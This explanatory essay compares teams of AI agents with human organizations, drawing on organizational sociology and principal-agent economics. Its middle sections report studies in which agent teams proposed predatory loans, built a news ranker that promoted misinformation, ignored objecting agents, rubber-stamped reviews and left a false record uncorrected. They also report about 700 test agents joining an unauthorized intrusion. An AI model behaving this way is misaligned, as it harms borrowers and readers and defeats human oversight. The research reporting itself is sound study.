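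Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measured teams of AI agents with a formula that economists use for research teams. If one researcher works at a speed of 1, *n* researchers work at a speed of *n*^λ, and λ = 1 means that they don't slow each other down at all. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that in September 2026 Ord estimated λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol. At 0.5, sixteen agents work as fast as four perfectly coordinated ones, and at 0.7 as fast as seven. Economists' estimates for human teams are in about the same range. This is surprising in light of Dai's question, because copies of one model should not have competing careers, yet they seem to lose about as much speed to working together as people do. Imas, Koh and Legg also conclude from Ord's work that adding agents gives roughly half the gain of letting a single agent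 reason for longer.

Such estimates rest on little data. OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents on a set of security tasks and a set of difficult web searches. Researchers fitted curves to these results for *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026). They estimated that 16 agents together wrote about four to five times as much text as one agent on the security tasks and six to twelve times as much on the searches, so each agent in a team wrote less on average than an agent working alone. They warned that three team sizes are too few to establish a law.

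Naam concludes that extra agents mostly make work faster. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this view. Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead of ten or thirty after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. However, researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found that teams scored higher than single agents on certain tests even when the single agents had ample time and resources, and one task was completed only by a team. These results are the kind of evidence needed to support the group claim, but they come from a handful of tasks.

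The most famous case does not help to decide the matter. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run with about 10,000 agents working at once. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that nobody attempted the problem with a single agent. In an interview that month, Brown said he had no evidence that all 10,000 were necessary, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He gave most of the credit to the strength of the underlying model and would not give even 10 per cent to the multi-agent approach. *Organizing Intelligence* extends his estimate to recent AI breakthroughs in general, but he was talking about Navier–Stokes. His estimate is also one researcher's judgement, which nobody can check without a single-agent run.

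### Which tasks divide well

Teams are most likely to succeed at tasks that let their members work in parallel. *s3* (2026) tested two tasks that differ in this way, training four agents to cooperate and then running larger teams. In one task the agents searched different places, and only one had to succeed. Even agents that never communicated did better as their number grew, since more searchers meant more chances to succeed, and six agents that did communicate nearly matched eight trained to work alone. In the other task each agent held a piece of information, and the team needed every piece. Trained cooperation helped a great deal, but all the methods struggled with sixteen agents, since a larger team had more pieces to collect.

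Building software lies somewhere between the two. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that develop websites, adding agents improved token efficiency at first, then made little difference, and then reduced it. The worked example of the best team size follows the same pattern. For *Avalon-M1*, researchers measured part of the reason. As they added agents, code grew more slowly than the number of agents, while public messages grew faster, much as Brooks described in human software teams.

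Checkable steps stop errors from spreading. In the Hanoi puzzle, fresh agents could judge every move from the position alone, but the relay players couldn't quickly check one another's code and carried a single error through to the end. Automatic scoring also makes large searches worthwhile. For *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), physicists had agents look for theoretical materials with a particular property, and each candidate got a numerical score. A swarm that shared its findings beat isolated agents with the same instructions, tools and quota. In a swarm of 48 searchers, nine agents set all 44 successive records. The other agents may still have been useful, since nobody knew beforehand which nine would succeed, and some records built on other agents' findings. The Microsoft and Berkeley team likewise found that teams helped most on long tasks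 where agents could check their progress.

A known way of splitting a task is harder to notice, because a system that has one may seem to have found it unaided. Pandoc, for example, has separate components for reading and writing each format, with a common representation of the document in between, so a programmer can add a reader for one format without touching the writer for another. The agents in *Agensh* deserve some credit for organizing themselves, but they were working on a program whose design is public and which was very probably in GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on, moved agents between versions and passed ideas between groups.

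AI models may be learning to do this part too. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to have to design organizations for AI agents, much as founders design companies. He now thinks models can learn to organize work. He bases this on using the systems, not on a controlled comparison. Wilson Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, is more reserved about earlier efforts by his company, Cursor, which sells programming tools. Its agents built a web browser from scratch as a proof of concept, but the result fell far short of polished software. Browsers are also familiar programs with detailed public standards, so this was not a new problem in Wentworth's sense.

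A direct test of his claim would use a task that nobody has yet divided and compare a team with a single agent that has the same number of tokens. To win, the team would have to find the split itself. The test would still restrict only what each agent sees, because GPT-5.6 Sol can write code, discuss history and plan a search in any role.

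## Goals that no member holds

A team of AI agents that builds a web browser or searches for new materials works toward a goal that somebody gave it, and experimenters can measure how close it gets. The safety claim depends on whether the team also pursues other goals, which experimenters measure less often. People have long suspected human organizations of doing this, complaining that a ministry exists to produce forms or that a party cares more about its offices than its cause.

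Some of these complaints are about leaders who want something they do not admit. Others describe an emergent goal, which is an aim that an organization's behaviour serves although no member set or holds it. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a charity's head office keeps growing while its clinics close. The director may like a large staff. An observer could check whether the office still grows under a new director. If it does, the cause is probably something that outlasted the old director, such as a budget that rewards departments for spending.

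The observer could also test for a goal by blocking the growth. If the board freezes hiring and the head office starts paying consultants instead, the charity has found another route to the same result, as something with a goal would. If the growth stops, it was more likely a habit or a side effect.

### Rules that replace their purpose

The sociologist Robert Merton described one way an organization can drift in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An agency needs its officials to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and promotes those who do. Over the years the officials come to value the rules for their own sake, which Merton called a displacement of goals. They then apply the rules even in cases the rules were not written for, so the discipline that makes the agency reliable in ordinary cases makes it fail in unusual ones.

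One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. According to a newspaper report that Merton quotes, the Department of Labor ruled that Balchen had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American ship, with an American expedition, to a base called Little America.

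Nobody at the department needed to want Balchen kept out, and new officials with the same training would probably have ruled the same way, so the refusal did not depend on a leader's hidden aim. But keeping him out does not look like the department's goal either. If Congress had waived the residence rule, the officials would have processed his papers without looking for another reason to refuse him. Merton's essay rests on examples and reasoning, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

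### Organizations that outlive their purpose

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, thought an organization's survival could become its aim. His example was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), which was officially committed to replacing capitalism. He knew the party well because he had been an active member from 1902 to 1907 (*Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*, Jacobin, 2024). He was also a disappointed radical who found it timid, so he had a motive for thinking badly of it.

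Michels thought workers had to organize despite the problem. The extracts from his 1911 book reprinted as *Oligarchy* begin by claiming that organization is the only way a class can create a collective will. But ordinary members cannot run a large party in their spare time, so it needs full-time officials, who come to control it. The party gave these officials a better income and a higher social position than most of them had as workers. According to the encyclopedia article *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the party became an end in itself for this small elite instead of a means to revolution.

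In August 1914, three years after the book appeared, the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war, and many readers took the vote as confirmation of the book's argument. August Bebel, the party's long-serving leader, had died the year before, so its caution had outlasted him. But the vote has other explanations. Many German workers were patriotic, and the government presented the war as a defence against Russia.

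Michels's account is partly about private interests, since the officials had salaries to protect. Still, none of them had to want the party to give up its revolution. One might refuse to risk a newspaper the police could close, while another protected the strike fund. Enough decisions like these would produce a party that avoided every serious risk, even if each official believed the revolution would come later.

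A charity is a cleaner test than a party because it can achieve its goal. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and thousands of volunteers raised money for it, as e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* recounts. In April 1955 the foundation announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. According to VCU Libraries, annual cases in the United States fell from 35,000 in 1953 to 5,600 in 1957.

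That year, the sociologist David Sills published *The Volunteers*, a study of the foundation that was mainly about its local chapters and their volunteers, according to a review in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*. Sills found that many volunteers valued the foundation for more than its work on polio, and he expected it to adopt a new purpose instead of closing. In 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis. It still exists as the March of Dimes and now works mainly on the health of mothers and babies.

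The foundation therefore acted as an organization with a survival goal would, and found a new mission when its old one ended. But at least one member held that goal too. Basil O'Connor, the foundation's head, wanted it to continue and said so in public. According to an interview in Columbia University's oral history collection, he told reporters on the day of the vaccine announcement that the foundation was considering work on mental health. The March of Dimes also outlasted O'Connor, who died in 1972, so its survival did not depend on him alone, but later leaders presumably wanted it to continue as well.

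The volunteers did not obviously do anything wrong. They had a working fundraising network and a choice of other diseases to fight. The foundation passed the new-goal check by taking up new diseases in 1958, although critics of bureaucracy would call this self-preservation. Organizations with general competence will tend to be capable of such a change, because people who can adapt to an unforeseen task can also adapt to the loss of the original one.

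Government agencies do not always survive. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that 148 of the 175 American federal agencies in his sample from 1923 still existed fifty years later, but David Lewis found in 2002 that 62 per cent of the agencies created after 1946 had been terminated by 1997. Sometimes the people in charge help to close an agency. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s, campaigned for the deregulation of American airlines, and the board shut at the end of 1984 because it had little left to regulate. The board's failure to resist him more successfully suggests that survival is not a strong goal of every organization.

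### Selection without intention

Organizations can come to look devoted to growth even if nobody inside them cares about it. In a 1950 analogy by the economist Armen Alchian, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago and choose their roads at random, but only one road has petrol stations. After a while, all the cars still moving are on that road. An observer might wrongly credit their drivers with good planning.

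Suppose a hundred charities start with equal incomes. Fifty run fundraising campaigns that raise their income by 10 per cent a year. The other fifty prefer to spend the money on their work, and their income grows by 2 per cent a year. After thirty years, the first group's income has multiplied by 1.10^30, or about 17.4, and the second group's by 1.02^30, or about 1.8. The campaigning charities now receive 17.4/(17.4 + 1.8), or about 91 per cent, of all the money. Money has shifted towards charities that are good at campaigning, although no charity has changed its policy and the directors of the campaigning charities may believe that they campaign only for the sake of the sick.

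Some evidence suggests that selection among real businesses works on what brings in money and not directly on doing the job well. In a 2008 study of American plants that made simple products such as concrete, block ice and plywood, the economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated how efficiently a plant produced from how much demand it faced. They found that demand mattered more for a plant's survival.

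Selection requires no leader with a hidden aim, and it also gets around obstacles. If a government restricted charity advertising, charities that grew by some other method would take over. However, the adaptation happens in the whole population of charities, which is not an organization because it has no joint result and no distinct roles. Selection among organizations is also slow. Firms do not have offspring that closely resemble them, and managers copy successful rivals or change course long before thirty years have passed.

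### Three judges and a contract

A small group can reach a conclusion that its members reject, even when they vote honestly and there are no careers to protect and no selection. Legal theorists noticed this in courts, and philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose a defendant must pay damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges disagree about the facts.

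| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's three answers are inconsistent. If the court votes only on the conclusion, the defendant does not have to pay, and the court cannot explain why, because a majority accepts every reason for paying. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, the defendant has to pay, although two of the three judges think this is wrong.

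This combination is not especially rare. A judge can answer the two factual questions in four ways, so three judges have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sets of answers. The dilemma arises in six of them, where one judge says yes to both questions, another only to the first, and the third only to the second. If all 64 sets were equally likely, the dilemma would come up about 9 per cent of the time. Real judges who see the same evidence would probably agree more often, which would make the dilemma less common.

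A group that votes on three premises can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines three employees who own their firm and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the device works, and the cost is bearable. Each employee doubts a different point, so all three oppose the purchase. But each point has a two-to-one majority, so if the firm votes on the points separately, it will buy the device.

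Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule removes the difficulty entirely. A rule cannot accept every consistent combination of members' views, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and still guarantee that the group's answers are complete and consistent. In *Group Agency* (2011) they argue that a court or a firm needs consistent attitudes because it has to stand by its earlier commitments, and that to stay consistent it must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. The group's attitudes still depend on the members' attitudes, but nobody can infer the group's view of one question from the members' views of that question alone. List and Pettit conclude that some groups are agents with beliefs and aims of their own.

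The proof shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but more is needed to show that a group has aims of its own. The employees can see the odd result and vote again, and they chose the procedure. Whoever decides whether a meeting votes on the premises or on the conclusion can sometimes decide the outcome, so an unpopular result may be the aim of the person who wrote the agenda. The result comes closer to being an aim of the group if the firm treats the decision as settled, hires somebody to install the device and refuses later requests because they conflict with the decision.

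### AI consultants and a predatory loan

Researchers can study these questions more directly in AI systems, because they can give a team and a single agent the same model and task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, did this with 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They call their teams of agents AI organizations.

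Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, emailed one another, and produced a proposal for a client. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents that approved one another's work. One program had to recommend news articles, and the other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers designed every task so that the client's business goal conflicted with an ethical limit.

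On average, the organizations scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics, which meant following the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the consulting jobs, several language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's average ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the organization's.

Part of this gap came from refusals. A single agent sometimes refused the job, which earned a very high ethics score but was useless to the client. When the researchers excluded all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, 78 per cent of the original.

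One client was a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. Its most profitable customers included poorer households and members of minorities, who often refinanced or paid late fees. The single agent refused to target them and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The organization proposed seeking customers in low-income areas, selling them loans with automatic refinancing offers, and preparing paperwork to satisfy regulators. In a shorter account on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 and 0.35.

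Language models' ratings might depend more on cautious wording than on good conduct, so the researchers also paid people to rate 74 of the proposals. They told the raters to judge what each proposal would do if carried out, without telling them which system had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, but the difference is too large to come from polite wording alone.

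### How a team loses a limit

Records of the agents' actions suggest two main causes. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, considered only those jobs. If the manager did not write an ethical limit into a subtask, the agent doing it usually ignored the limit, whereas an agent working alone had the whole problem in view. Second, when an agent did object, the others often carried on without it, ignoring its emails and then no longer writing to it. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mostly from those that had cooperated. Some agents that noticed a problem kept helping and added a warning to the plan instead of opposing it.

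The reviewers in the programming teams did not help much. They tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Shen and colleagues think having a reviewer may make agents less careful, because each agent assumes somebody else is responsible.

In one extreme run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation saying that the program should minimise misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that placed articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Of the 50 articles that the program recommended, 88 per cent were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent's program. It also got more views, 4.1 million against 2.7 million. Judging by the code, its author may have been making a list of suspicious articles for somebody to check. If so, the program promoted false news because the two agents had different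 ideas of what the list was for, which would be a serious failure of coordination with no aim behind it.

It is less clear what would prevent such failures. Shen and colleagues state that simple reviews do not close the gap, but they report no results for that experiment. They do report results for 90 consulting organizations of 3 to 16 agents, arranged in hierarchies, flat groups and other patterns. The arrangement made little difference, much less than the share of agents that the researchers had told to ignore ethics.

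Changing the model helped most. With Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, the ethics gap on the 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.48 to 0.045 in the consulting jobs and from 0.15 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, although single agents and organizations both behaved better.

Sonnet 4, another Claude model, had a gap similar to Opus 4.1's, but two OpenAI models had no consistent gap. That is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organizations hardly functioned. All of these models are also well behind the best ones of autumn 2026, and we can't infer from Opus 4.5 how newer models would do.

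Smaller experiments give weaker evidence of the same pattern. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated service company in which five agents handled a customer's outage. Each explained the cause in terms of its own department. The finance and engineering agents both left out a decision to hold an approval, and the company's records ended up showing the clock for compensating the customer as stopped when it should still have been running. All five agents later received the decisive evidence, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same events got it right. However, the blogger had first tried several other set-ups in which the team stayed honest, so the experiment shows that such drift can happen, though not that it is usual.

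*Differences in Alignment Behaviour between Single-Agent and Multi-Agent AI Systems* reports a test in which agents looked after survivors of a plane crash. A single agent took command and became rather authoritarian, while a team of three was more collaborative and less stable. With three runs of each, the researchers could not tell whether the difference came from teamwork, from their set-up or from chance.

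### Following the majority

The agents in an AI consultancy have different jobs, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their interaction. Two groups of researchers studied agents without different jobs. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had agents choose between two opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, or cats and dogs. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and stated its own, with no memory of what it had said before.

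Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the results. Let *m* be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everybody supports opinion B to +1 if everybody supports opinion A. The probability that an agent chooses A is

P = ½ [tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, β is how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* is its own leaning toward A.

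If β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 60 per cent of the time, so the group drifts toward A. If 95 out of 100 agents start on B, *m* = −0.9 and an agent chooses A only 4 per cent of the time. Since about 5 per cent of the group already supports A, the group stays where it is, with nearly all of its members supporting B even though the model is biased toward A.

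With a stronger leaning of *h* = 0.4, an agent in the same group chooses A about 12 per cent of the time. Support for A therefore rises above 5 per cent, each new supporter makes A more attractive to the next agent, and eventually the whole group switches to A. De Marzo and colleagues derive a formula that puts the dividing line at *h* = 0.27 for β = 2. In the simulations they ran to check it, groups recovered when *h* was above the line and stayed stuck otherwise.

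More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs were on the stuck side for one version of Google's Gemma, and about 30 per cent for a small OpenAI model. Agents that never changed their minds could also permanently change a group's opinion. In one case, a group of 50 kept its new opinion after the researchers added 35 such agents and then removed them. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect, because the model's leaning was too strong.

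Some of this conformity may come from the set-up. The agents had no information except the others' choices, and a person in that position might follow the majority too. The researchers use "misaligned" to mean that a group supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. Such a reversal is harmless when the choice is between cats and dogs, and people disagree about the right answer to many of the political questions.

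Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that a group can also develop a preference that its members lack. Agents met in random pairs, and each agent chose one of two words. Both gained points if their words matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Nobody asked the agents to agree on one word across the whole population, but they nearly always did.

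GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but populations of three agreed on "African" in 60 per cent of runs. The share rose to 72 per cent with ten agents, 98 per cent with a hundred, and nearly all runs with a thousand. Single agents running on a Llama model leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more settled on "gay". The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

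To study groups that large, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then ran the simulations from these records. They point out that the misalignment they describe is between the individual and the group, rather than with human values. A developer who tested the system with ten agents could easily miss what it would do with a thousand, and could not predict it by questioning one agent.

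### Weak goals and separate powers

Organizations that drift from their official purpose usually do so clumsily. In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described universities as places where problems, solutions and people meet more or less by chance, and where a decision often depends on who turned up. Many firms have conflicting aims, such as when the sales department promises quick delivery and the production department wants long runs of the same item. Organizations like these have trouble pursuing their official purpose, so they are unlikely to pursue a secret one efficiently.

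An organization's behaviour also leaves traces, such as budgets, minutes and the accounts of former employees, which can reveal what it spends its effort on even if its leaders say something else. Volkswagen hid its emissions cheating for years, but in 2014 researchers found high emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment, without needing to know who at the company had decided what. AI organizations leave traces too. Shen and colleagues could work out why the proposals were unethical largely because the agents wrote to one another in plain English.

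People can also divide an organization so that one part checks another. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics thought it favored promotion. Congress split it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission. The International Typographical Union, the American printers' union, is a well-known exception to Michels's law. It had two parties that regularly replaced each other in office, as Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described in a 1956 study. Printers had unusual advantages, including strong local branches and leaders who could return to a well-paid trade.

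Such checks work only if the checker has some power and a separate view of the facts. The reviewers in Shen's programming teams had the authority to reject bad work but rarely looked for it. The objecting consultants did look for problems, but nobody had to answer their emails. Having many agents is no protection in itself. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing joined an unauthorized intrusion into another company's systems.

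### Whether "goal" is the right word

Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, warned sociologists against confusing people's conscious motives with the objective consequences of what they do, because the two vary independently. A residence rule can keep out a polar explorer even if nobody wants it to, so the exclusion alone does not show that it was the department's goal.

The word "goal" is more useful if it helps an observer predict what an organization will do in new circumstances. In 1955, somebody who thought that the polio foundation had a goal of surviving could have predicted that it would find another cause, though not which one. Assuming the same goal would have been misleading about the Civil Aeronautics Board. Some of De Marzo's groups went back to their old opinion after a disturbance, but that isn't enough to show that they had a goal, since a ball in a bowl also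 rolls back to the bottom. Like the ball, the agents in those groups had only one move, whereas the polio foundation had to choose a disease, persuade its volunteers and raise money for something new.

By this standard, Shen's organizations have not been shown to have goals of their own. They mostly pursued what the client had asked for and lost a limit that their members would have respected alone. An organization with a harmful goal should choose harmful plans even when they bring the client no advantage, and there is a little evidence that these organizations did not. In a variant of the experiment, Shen and colleagues told the agents to ignore ethics. On two of the ten consulting jobs, about hospital costs and interest-free credit, the organizations still produced proposals that were both effective and ethical. This fits indifference better than malice, though the bank's loans would harm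 borrowers either way.

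## Members whose interests differ from the organization's

The officials who ruled that Bernt Balchen had interrupted his residence gained nothing by it. A sales clerk who invents a customer to earn a bonus is a simpler case because his motive is clear. Much of what goes wrong in organizations happens because members have their own aims and nobody can fully see what they do or know. Anyone who uses organizations as evidence has to count these failures too.

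### Hidden effort and hidden knowledge

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder can skip the undercoat, and the homeowner will not know until the paint peels. Economists call this hidden action. They call it hidden information when the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't. For example, the builder may know that a cheaper design would do, but not say so because he earns more from the expensive one.

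*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) uses professional cycling as an example of both problems. Riders' fitness varies a great deal over a three-week race, and each rider knows more about his own condition than his teammates do. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his managers once made the team work for an unwell leader on a day when Cavendish was strong. A rider who wants the team's support has a reason to claim that he feels well, and the teammates who are supposed to help him have a reason to save their energy.

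In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the costs that arise when a principal delegates work to an agent whose interests differ. A manager who owns the whole firm pays the full price of a grander office. If he sells 95 per cent of the shares, each dollar the firm spends on the office costs him only five cents, so he will buy things that are worth less to him than they cost the firm. Jensen and Meckling divided the total cost into what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains despite both.

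### Paying for what is easy to count

A principal who cannot watch the agent can pay for results instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this often does harm when a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so the bonus may draw teachers away from encouraging them.

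The best bonus for teaching basic skills depends on how much it draws teachers away from other kinds of teaching. Suppose that one unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1 to the school, that the test measures basic skills perfectly, and that teachers do some of the other kind without extra pay. Each extra unit of basic skills that the bonus produces takes *c* units from the rest, so the school gains 1 − *c*, and the best bonus per unit is also 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.6, the school should pay 0.4. If an hour spent on one kind of teaching replaces an hour spent on the other, *c* is 1 and the school should pay a flat salary, even with a perfect test. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, *c* is negative and the best bonus is greater than 1. An unreliable test makes the best bonus smaller, because teachers dislike pay that depends on luck.

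Economists had struggled to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages when their workers would respond to incentives, and this model gives a reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to fast-food chains. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees, who run very similar restaurants, keep at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties. A franchisee also gains if the restaurant becomes more valuable, so he has a reason not to neglect it to raise this month's sales. This evidence is consistent with the theory, but Holmstrom and Milgrom did not collect it as a test.

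An employer can also change the job instead of the pay. In the model, the employer does best to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, even if the two are equally able. The employer can also forbid competing activities, such as private business in office hours. Some narrow jobs in organizations may therefore exist because employers cannot trust their staff or measure their work, rather than because a wider job would be too much for one mind.

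### Ten people who share equally

Measurement is harder still when several people produce one result together, the subject of *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1982). In a small example, each of *n* members chooses an effort *e* at a cost of *e*²/2. The team's output is the sum of the efforts, and the members share it equally.

One more unit of effort adds one unit of output, but the member who makes it receives only 1/*n* of that. He chooses *e* to maximise

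*e*/*n* − *e*²/2,

and the slope of this is zero at *e* = 1/*n*. For the team as a whole, the best effort maximises *e* − *e*²/2 for each member, which gives *e* = 1.

With ten members, each therefore chooses 0.1 instead of 1. His net gain is 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095, compared with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if everyone chose 1. The team loses 81 per cent of its possible gain, even though nobody has cheated or broken an agreement. Ten people working separately would each get 0.5, because each would keep everything he made. If teamwork multiplied the output of every effort by *k*, each member's net gain would be 0.095*k*², so teamwork would have to make effort about 2.3 times as productive for the team to do as well as ten people working alone.

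Changing how the team shares its output does not solve this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's paper, gives the proof. Suppose all ten members are making the best level of effort, and one slacks a little, so that output falls by a small amount *d*. He saves about *d* in effort, so his pay must fall by at least *d* to deter him. But nobody can tell who slacked, so everybody's pay must fall by *d*, and total pay must fall by 10*d*. A team that shares out everything it produces can cut total pay only by the amount output has fallen, which is *d*.

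The team can avoid this problem if someone outside it keeps whatever the members aren't paid. For example, an owner could pay each member 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. A member who makes the full effort then gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and one who slacks gets no pay. Holmstrom argued that this gives firms with a separate owner an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among the people who do the work.

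The owner then has interests of his own. He receives 1 unit if output reaches 10, but if output is 9.9 he keeps all of it, so he could pay one member 2 units to slack slightly and still keep 7.9. The economists Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out this temptation in 1984. The scheme also fails if each member expects the others to do nothing, because reaching 10 alone would take too much effort.

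Real people are less selfish than the members in the model. In laboratory games where each player decides how much to put into a common pot, players typically begin by contributing around half of what they have, though selfish players would contribute nothing. Contributions usually decline as the game is repeated. Members of a real team can also see a good deal of one another's work, so an 81 per cent loss is a risk in large groups where effort is anonymous, but shouldn't be expected in an ordinary office.

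### Two million accounts

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted a reputation for selling several products to each customer. It paid branch staff for meeting its sales goals. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, described the result.

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016), thousands of employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Some bonuses required new accounts to be funded, so employees temporarily moved money into them from the customers' other accounts. Employees also applied for credit cards in customers' names, activated debit cards with PINs they had made up, and signed customers up for online banking with email addresses that were not the customers' own.

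The bank's own analysis, covering May 2011 to July 2015, found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. In 2017, a wider review covering 2009 to 2016 raised the total of potentially unauthorised accounts to about 3.5 million.

The accounts brought the bank very little money. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred some $2 million in fees, and about 14,000 of the cards incurred another $403,145. The CFPB (2016) lists penalties of $185 million across three authorities, on top of refunds. The accounts make more sense as a way for staff to meet targets than as a plan to collect fees. The growing sales figures also gave managers something to show investors.

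The case fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory closely. The bank paid staff for the number of accounts they opened, which was easy to count, but it needed customers who wanted those accounts. It could have checked for consent, for instance by requiring a signature, so the measure was poor partly because it had not spent enough on a better one. The *Consent Order* (2016) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal supervisor, blames deficient risk management and oversight of sales practices.

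Between January 2011 and September 2016, Wells Fargo caught and dismissed about 5,300 employees for cheating to meet sales goals, but it kept the goals, so the remaining employees had the same reason to cheat. In a 2020 settlement with the Justice Department, the bank paid $3 billion and accepted that senior managers had known of the cheating for years. More monitoring does little good if the people who receive the reports gain from the misconduct.

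### Roads in Java

The bank's records show that members cheat, but not how much less they would have cheated under closer monitoring. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured this with an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The projects' budgets averaged about $8,900 and came from a programme financed by the World Bank. In each village, a team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money.

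Normally, a project had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts, which typically contain 10 to 20 villages each. Before construction began, he told the 283 study villages in those subdistricts that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a village meeting. The other 325 villages kept the usual chance of an audit.

Olken then estimated how much each road had actually cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to measure the layers, surveyors asked suppliers in other villages about prices, and interviewers asked workers about wages. Since some sand blows away on any building site, he also built four short roads to see how much material disappears without theft. He subtracted his estimate from the cost the village had reported and called the difference missing spending.

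In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent where an audit was certain. This reduction of 8.5 percentage points is close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and one of the three ways of calculating it gives only 4.8. Including the culverts and walls built alongside the roads gives a reduction of about 9 points by all three methods. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so the threat of inspection must have caused most of the reduction.

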